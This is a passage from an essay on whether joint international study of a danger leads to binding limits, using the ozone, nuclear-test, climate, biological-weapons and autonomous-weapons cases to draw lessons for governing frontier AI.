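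The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that thin evidence is a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" reason to postpone substantive rules, which would make up most of a binding limit. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, documenting shutdown procedures, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and China three, while the United States and Britain had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

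Critics fear that such rules will lead to heavier ones, much as the American delegation treated the UN Panel as a first step towards regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This argument is convincing within one country but less so between rival states, because a government may accept that its own regulators should see a company's documents but not want a rival to see them.

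States could deal with part of that problem by agreeing to impose the same duties at home and to share only information that concerns the others, such as reports of an AI agent breaking into a foreign network. The duties would not depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be, so governments that disagree about the danger could accept them now. If a government asks for more evidence but will not require its companies to supply any, the others have good reason to suspect that it wants to delay.

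## When earlier joint studies led to limits and when they did not

Since the 1950s, governments have several times tried studying a danger together before limiting it, so the argument does not have to rest on models and student experiments. Joint studies preceded treaties on the ozone layer, nuclear tests and greenhouse gases. States also had experts examine how to verify the ban on biological weapons and what rules autonomous weapons might need, but no new limit has followed in either case. Useful questions about each case are who did the studying, what governments wanted to know, what the experts found, how long any limit took, and what else could explain the result.

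### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Three years later the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the Co-ordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, where scientists from governments, UN agencies and industry regularly reviewed the research. Governments mainly wanted to know how much ozone would disappear if emissions continued.

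The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. Governments adopted their first ozone treaty in March 1985, when the forecasts were at their lowest.

The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* obliges its parties to cooperate in research and exchange information, but sets no numerical limit on any gas. Parties must also adopt measures against activities "should it be found" that these damage the ozone layer or are likely to. The convention doesn't specify who makes the finding, so a reluctant government could claim that nobody had made it yet. But it created a conference of the parties that reviews the science and can adopt protocols, provided that the secretariat circulates the draft six months ahead.

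Less than two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third, which no model had predicted. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, a year before the Convention came into force.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required each party to hold its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, and then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. It required only a freeze for halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled gases per person could delay every step by ten years.

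The protocol also tied these figures to further study. From 1990, and at least every four years after that, the parties had to reassess the controls with the help of expert panels. The 50% cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise in light of those assessments. Opponents therefore could not stop the cut through scientific doubt alone, because they still had to win a vote. An earlier UNEP draft would have made the cut easier to cancel, since the two-thirds majority had to represent only half of the world's consumption. That draft also left open whether the cut would come eight or ten years after the protocol took effect, and the final date was nine and a half years after.

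Another clause let the parties tighten the limits on gases that the protocol already covered. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption of those gases could decide, and the decision bound every party six months later, including those that had voted against it. The parties soon used this power, agreeing in 1990 to end the use of these CFCs by 2000 and in 1992 to bring the date for developed countries forward to 1996. As a result, the 50% cut never took effect in those countries as written.

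A treaty on frontier AI could use this rule, but it would need to weight votes differently. If it weighted them by computing power, the United States would have a veto because of its share of the largest AI clusters.

The study was only one reason for the success. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It had worked on substitutes in the 1970s but shelved them because customers would not pay more while CFCs were legal and cheap. A limit would create a market for substitutes, and DuPont had a good chance of leading it. The protocol also required members to stop importing the controlled gases from non-members within a year of its taking effect, which gave countries a financial reason to join.

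The United States also expected to gain far more from the Montreal Protocol than it would spend. US government estimates, cited by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), put the benefits to the country at about $3.6 trillion, largely from avoided skin cancers, and the cost at $21 billion. Even if no other country had taken part, US cuts would have brought it more than $1.3 trillion. Formal models of treaties assume that no state gains by holding back alone, but here the most important state did. The explanation based on cost partly depends on the joint study and doesn't compete with it, because nobody could have estimated the number of skin cancers without the research on ozone.

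### Nuclear tests

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four communist countries. Their governments had asked them whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed, which was a narrower question than whether tests were harmful or should be banned.

The scientists agreed that it could. They proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships, which would detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The number of posts was something of a compromise, since the American side had started from about 650, to catch much smaller explosions, and the Soviet side from about 110. Even with this network, nobody could tell between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year from explosions at a distance, and inspectors would have to visit some of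 those sites.

The day after the conference closed, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate, and talks began on 31 October. No other study in these five cases led to negotiations so fast. But in January 1959 the American delegation presented data from underground tests the United States had carried out the previous autumn. The seismic signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, so the same network would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. American scientists then worked out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The Soviet government thought the technical questions were settled and saw these findings as an excuse to reopen the deal.

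The main dispute was over how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet territory. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union would allow three. The difference was probably less technical than it sounds, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded foreign inspectors as spies, and many American senators would have distrusted a ban with any number of inspections.

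In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect well enough with its own equipment. The treaty did not cover underground tests. Public anger about radioactive fallout and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, ten months earlier, did more to bring it about than any new research, though the 1958 study had helped to identify which tests were easy to police. All three countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years, and France and China stayed out of the treaty.

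The second study was slower and more practical. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which would design a system for exchanging earthquake data. Its mandate did not include judging whether the system was good enough for a ban, so the group could continue while relations between the superpowers got worse. Its members ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991. Governments therefore had a tested design when they opened negotiations in January 1994, and the General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996.

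The experts had already removed one reason for delay, but it is hard to credit them with the timing of the test ban. The Cold War had ended, Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing, and states without nuclear weapons wanted a ban in return for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. All 44 states it lists as having nuclear technology must ratify it, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's detection system nevertheless picked up all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It has 170 seismic stations, close to the number of land posts that experts proposed in 1958. Governments therefore have reliable shared evidence about nuclear testing but still lack the limit it was meant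 to support.

### Climate

The IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988, had a much broader job. Governments wanted to know whether human activity was warming the planet, what the effects would be and how they might respond. In its first assessment, in 1990, the panel was certain that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect. It could not yet pick out that effect in the temperature record, and thought unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more.

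Governments began negotiating within months, without waiting for it, and adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. Because the United States refused a binding target, the convention asked developed countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, in language too loose for any of them to breach. It also required the parties to review at their first conference whether this aim was adequate.

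At that review, in Berlin in April 1995, the parties decided that the commitments were inadequate and agreed to negotiate binding ones by 1997. The IPCC's stronger finding, that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, came eight months later. The review date set in the treaty therefore led to the talks, and the new finding can at most have helped them once they were under way.

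The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 committed developed countries as a group to emit at least 5% less in 2008 to 2012 than in 1990. It took effect in 2005, without the United States, and placed no limits on China, India or other developing countries. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

Climate science became firmer with each IPCC assessment between 1990 and 2001, but American support for binding limits did not grow with it, and President George W. Bush abandoned Kyoto in 2001. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries from limits or seriously harm the American economy. Sunstein cites an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Critics think such estimates undervalue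 the risk of catastrophe and the welfare of people far in the future. But a government that believed anything close to these figures had no selfish reason to join, however convincing it found the IPCC's assessments.

The Montreal Protocol also treated poor countries more leniently, so leniency alone can't explain Kyoto's failure. Montreal gave them more time to meet the same limits, whereas Kyoto set no limits for them. Kyoto also had no trade restrictions against countries outside the treaty, and fossil fuels had no substitute that was nearly as cheap.

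### Biological weapons

With biological weapons, the limit came first, and the question for study was how to verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". It met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, and assessed 21 measures, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites. The group agreed by consensus that no single measure would be reliable, but that some of them in combination could strengthen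 confidence that states were complying.

A special conference in 1994 accepted the report and opened talks on a binding protocol, which Tóth also led. By spring 2001 he had a draft of about 200 pages that provided for declarations of relevant laboratories and visits to check them. On 25 July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He said it would not catch cheats and would put American defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk. The talks stopped, and at a review conference in December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

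Part of this argument was technical. The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and a cheat can clean them in hours, so an inspector who finds nothing has learned little. VEREX had said much of this in milder language, which both sides could quote. Supporters took it to mean that a combination of measures would help, while the American government took it to mean that no measure would suffice.

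Politics mattered at least as much. American drug companies disliked the idea of inspectors in their plants, the Bush administration distrusted arms control treaties in general, and newspapers reported weeks later that the United States had secret biodefence projects it might have had to declare. American consent might not have been enough anyway, since Iran and several other states wanted the protocol to loosen export controls. The chemical industry, by contrast, had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993 while VEREX was still meeting. Private factories can therefore be inspected, in principle, if the industry sees an advantage in the treaty and inspectors know what to look for.

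### Autonomous weapons

The most recent case is also the closest to AI. Since 2014, states have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without further human decision. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that a review conference in December 2016 set up the group of governmental experts that took over these discussions. The Red Cross, academics and campaigners can contribute alongside government delegations.

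For years the group mainly discussed definitions and principles. In 2023 the parties asked it to draft the elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025, quoting the decision). The group could therefore draft what a treaty might contain, provided it left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

The group met for 30 days over three years, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he told delegates a week later that the group had agreed on a description of the weapons, on the need for human judgement and control, and on measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions and changes at the last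 minute. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but said that his government saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

By then, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, had said that the group's text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. The opponents were fewer but had stronger militaries. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were set to oppose binding rules, and that Washington had proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines.

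The review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November with a compromise. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the parties will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but they have not committed to making it binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the group may recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate".

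Both descriptions are fair. The parties have moved from discussing elements of an instrument to drafting one, and a majority would go further. But under the consensus rule, the states most likely to build these weapons can block an agreement to limit them. After the conference, the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The consensus rule does not always prevent agreement. In 1995 the same convention's members agreed to ban blinding lasers, but armies had not yet come to depend on those weapons, whereas military powers now expect large advantages from autonomy.

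Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write a treaty without the objectors, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. According to the Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin, In den Bosch mentioned the risk of such a breakaway in March. A separate treaty would come sooner and could be stricter, but the United States and Russia would presumably not join.

### Intervals between study and limit

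| Case | Joint study began | Next step | First binding limit | Years from start of study to limit | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1977 | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 10 | 1989 |
| Nuclear tests, Conference of Experts | 1958 | Negotiations from October 1958 | Partial ban, 1963 | 5 | 1963 |
| Nuclear tests, Group of Scientific Experts | 1976 | Negotiations from 1994 | Comprehensive ban, 1996 | 20 | No |
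| Climate | 1988 | Framework convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 9 | 2005 |
| Biological weapons, verification | 1992 | Negotiations from 1995 to 2001 | None | No limit | No |
| Autonomous weapons | 2017 | Two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument, 2026 | None | No limit after 9 | No |

The starting dates are partly a choice. The ozone case would be three years longer if counted from Molina and Rowland's paper, and the autonomous weapons case would be three years longer if counted from the first talks. The differences between the cases are large enough that these choices do not change the comparison.

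Even the shortest interval, five years, is longer than the time since the Bletchley summit, so the lack of a limit on frontier AI after three years is not a sign that joint study has failed. The record in the table is less reassuring about speed, because the fastest limit left out the hardest part of the problem and the other three took nine years or more. AI is also changing faster than any of these technologies did while governments studied them.

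A framework convention shortened the last stage, negotiating binding limits, for ozone but perhaps not for climate. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the Vienna Convention, and the Kyoto Protocol came five and a half years after the climate convention. The partial test ban had no framework convention, and its three negotiating governments finished the text in under two weeks once they had decided to leave out underground tests.

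### What the studies added

| Case | Cost of restraint to the leading powers | Checking compliance | Position of the leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Low, with substitutes in prospect | Fairly easy, with few producers | United States in favour, Western Europe hesitant and then in favour |
| Partial test ban | Moderate, since underground tests could continue | Possible from a state's own territory | United States, Soviet Union and Britain in favour, France and China against |
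| Comprehensive test ban | Low for states that had tested a great deal | Good and improving | Five main nuclear powers signed, and the US Senate refused consent |
| Climate | High | Fairly easy from energy statistics | United States signed Kyoto and never ratified it |
| Biological weapons protocol | Moderate, mostly for industry and defence laboratories | Poor | United States against |
| Autonomous weapons | High, by the military's own estimate | Poor, since software determines autonomy | United States and Russia against |

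Of the factors compared, the position of the leading powers best matches the outcomes. No limit took full effect against the wishes of a state whose participation it needed. This is nearly true by definition, though, because a state that wants a treaty signs it. It is more useful to ask why the leading powers wanted a limit. Cost explains much of this, and verification explains somewhat less. Compliance with the Kyoto Protocol was fairly easy to check, but the United States still did not ratify it. Compliance with a biological weapons protocol would have been hard to check, and its opponents also objected to the cost of trying.

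The studies made a clear difference in two ways. The seismologists built something negotiators could use, so when the politics changed in the 1990s, governments did not have to spend years arguing about whether detection was possible, as they had after 1958. The ozone panels gave governments a reason to act again. Once the Montreal Protocol existed, each assessment went to a meeting that could change the limits, and the parties made them much stricter twice within five years.

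There is less sign that a study persuaded an unwilling leading power to accept limits. The best candidate is a company, DuPont. In early March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify giving up CFCs. In mid-March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well, and by the end of the month DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had commercial reasons to welcome a phase-out, but the timing is hard to explain without the finding.

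Few companies make frontier AI, which helps, as it did with CFCs. Otherwise frontier AI looks more like the harder cases. The United States and China expect large economic and military gains from it, nobody is offering a safe substitute with the same abilities, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what a model will do. A study could still change the estimate of those gains, for example by showing that the leading developer's own country would bear much of the damage from an accident, as the evidence on skin cancer in Americans did in the ozone case.

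### The argument over expert communities

The best-known argument for the power of experts comes from the American political scientist Peter Haas. In a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, he described epistemic communities, which are networks of specialists who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it, which values are at stake and what policy they want. Governments facing a new technical problem are often unsure what their own interests are, so they ask these specialists, some of whom take posts in ministries and international agencies. The community's view gradually becomes the government's view. Experts can therefore change what states want as well as supply them with facts.

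Ozone was one of Haas's main examples. In his account, atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials at UNEP, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department kept pressing for controls, and Britain and France, where chemical producers had more influence, came to support them later. In the same journal issue, Emanuel Adler gave a similar account of the nuclear case, tracing how American strategists developed the idea of arms control and Soviet scientists introduced it in their own country.

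Karen Litfin found in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that people on both sides of the ozone negotiations accepted much the same science but drew different policies from it. She argued that the outcome depended on who framed the science and how, and that the framing changed after the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica made ozone loss look more frightening. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates did not base the Montreal Protocol on the Antarctic losses, because scientists could not yet explain them. Firm evidence that CFCs were responsible came two weeks after the signing, when scientists announced the results of research flights.

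A blunter objection is that countries' interests explain the pattern without reference to experts. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), sorted countries by how badly pollution would hurt them and how much it would cost them to cut it. Countries with much to lose and cheap remedies mostly pushed for strict rules on ozone and acid rain, while countries in the opposite position mostly resisted. James Sebenius offered a more sympathetic criticism in the same journal issue as Haas. He argued that even if experts persuade governments that a deal is worthwhile, someone still has to divide the gains, and the expert community needs enough allies to outweigh those who would block the deal.

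The dates offer a rough check on whether expert consensus is the main cause of agreements. If it is, limits should follow as the evidence gets stronger. This happened with ozone, where governments tightened limits in 1990 and 1992. But they signed the Vienna Convention when forecasts were at their mildest and the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved the cause, and American support for a climate treaty fell while the evidence grew. The 1958 consensus on detecting nuclear tests lasted less than five months. Haas's account therefore works better for tightening an existing limit than for agreeing a first one, which makes it less useful for frontier AI, where there are no binding international limits yet.

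He later gave a partial answer to the climate case in *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004). He argued that experts have more influence when governments stay out of their work while they are developing the knowledge, and that the IPCC was too closely tied to its member governments. This argument would favour the UN Panel, because governments cannot edit its text. The ozone panels complicate it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties chose the panels' composition and terms of reference and gave them a year to report. The parties did not edit the findings, but they had commissioned them for a decision they were about to make. Reporting in time for that decision may have mattered more to the panels' influence than distance from governments.

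### What five chosen cases cannot prove

These five cases are all famous, which makes them a biased sample. Expert groups whose reports went unread have left few histories, and including them would probably make joint study look less effective. The comparison also leaves out cases in which states skipped joint study, some of which still led to limits. The campaign for the landmine treaty, for example, relied mainly on the testimony of surgeons and victims, and governments already understood the harm mines cause without an expert panel.

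Support for a limit may also lead to a good study, rather than the reverse. A government that already wants a limit has good reason to pay for a serious study, and one that wants to avoid a limit can ask for a study with a vague question and no deadline. The Group of Scientific Experts might have done good work because Sweden was determined to get a test ban. If so, copying its methods without that determination would achieve less than the history suggests.

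There are too few cases to separate the explanations. Cost, substitutes, verification and great-power support can combine in sixteen ways even if each is simply present or absent, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The ozone case had all four in its favour, so it can't show which were necessary. The cases aren't independent either. The climate negotiators deliberately copied the ozone treaties, and the United States was decisive in every case, so some of the apparent pattern in joint studies may instead reflect American politics.

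We cannot know whether governments would have agreed the Montreal Protocol without the Co-ordinating Committee set up in 1977, but we can rule out the strongest claims about joint study. It does not reliably lead to a limit, as the biological weapons talks showed. Nor do governments need scientific certainty before they accept a limit, since they signed the Protocol without it.
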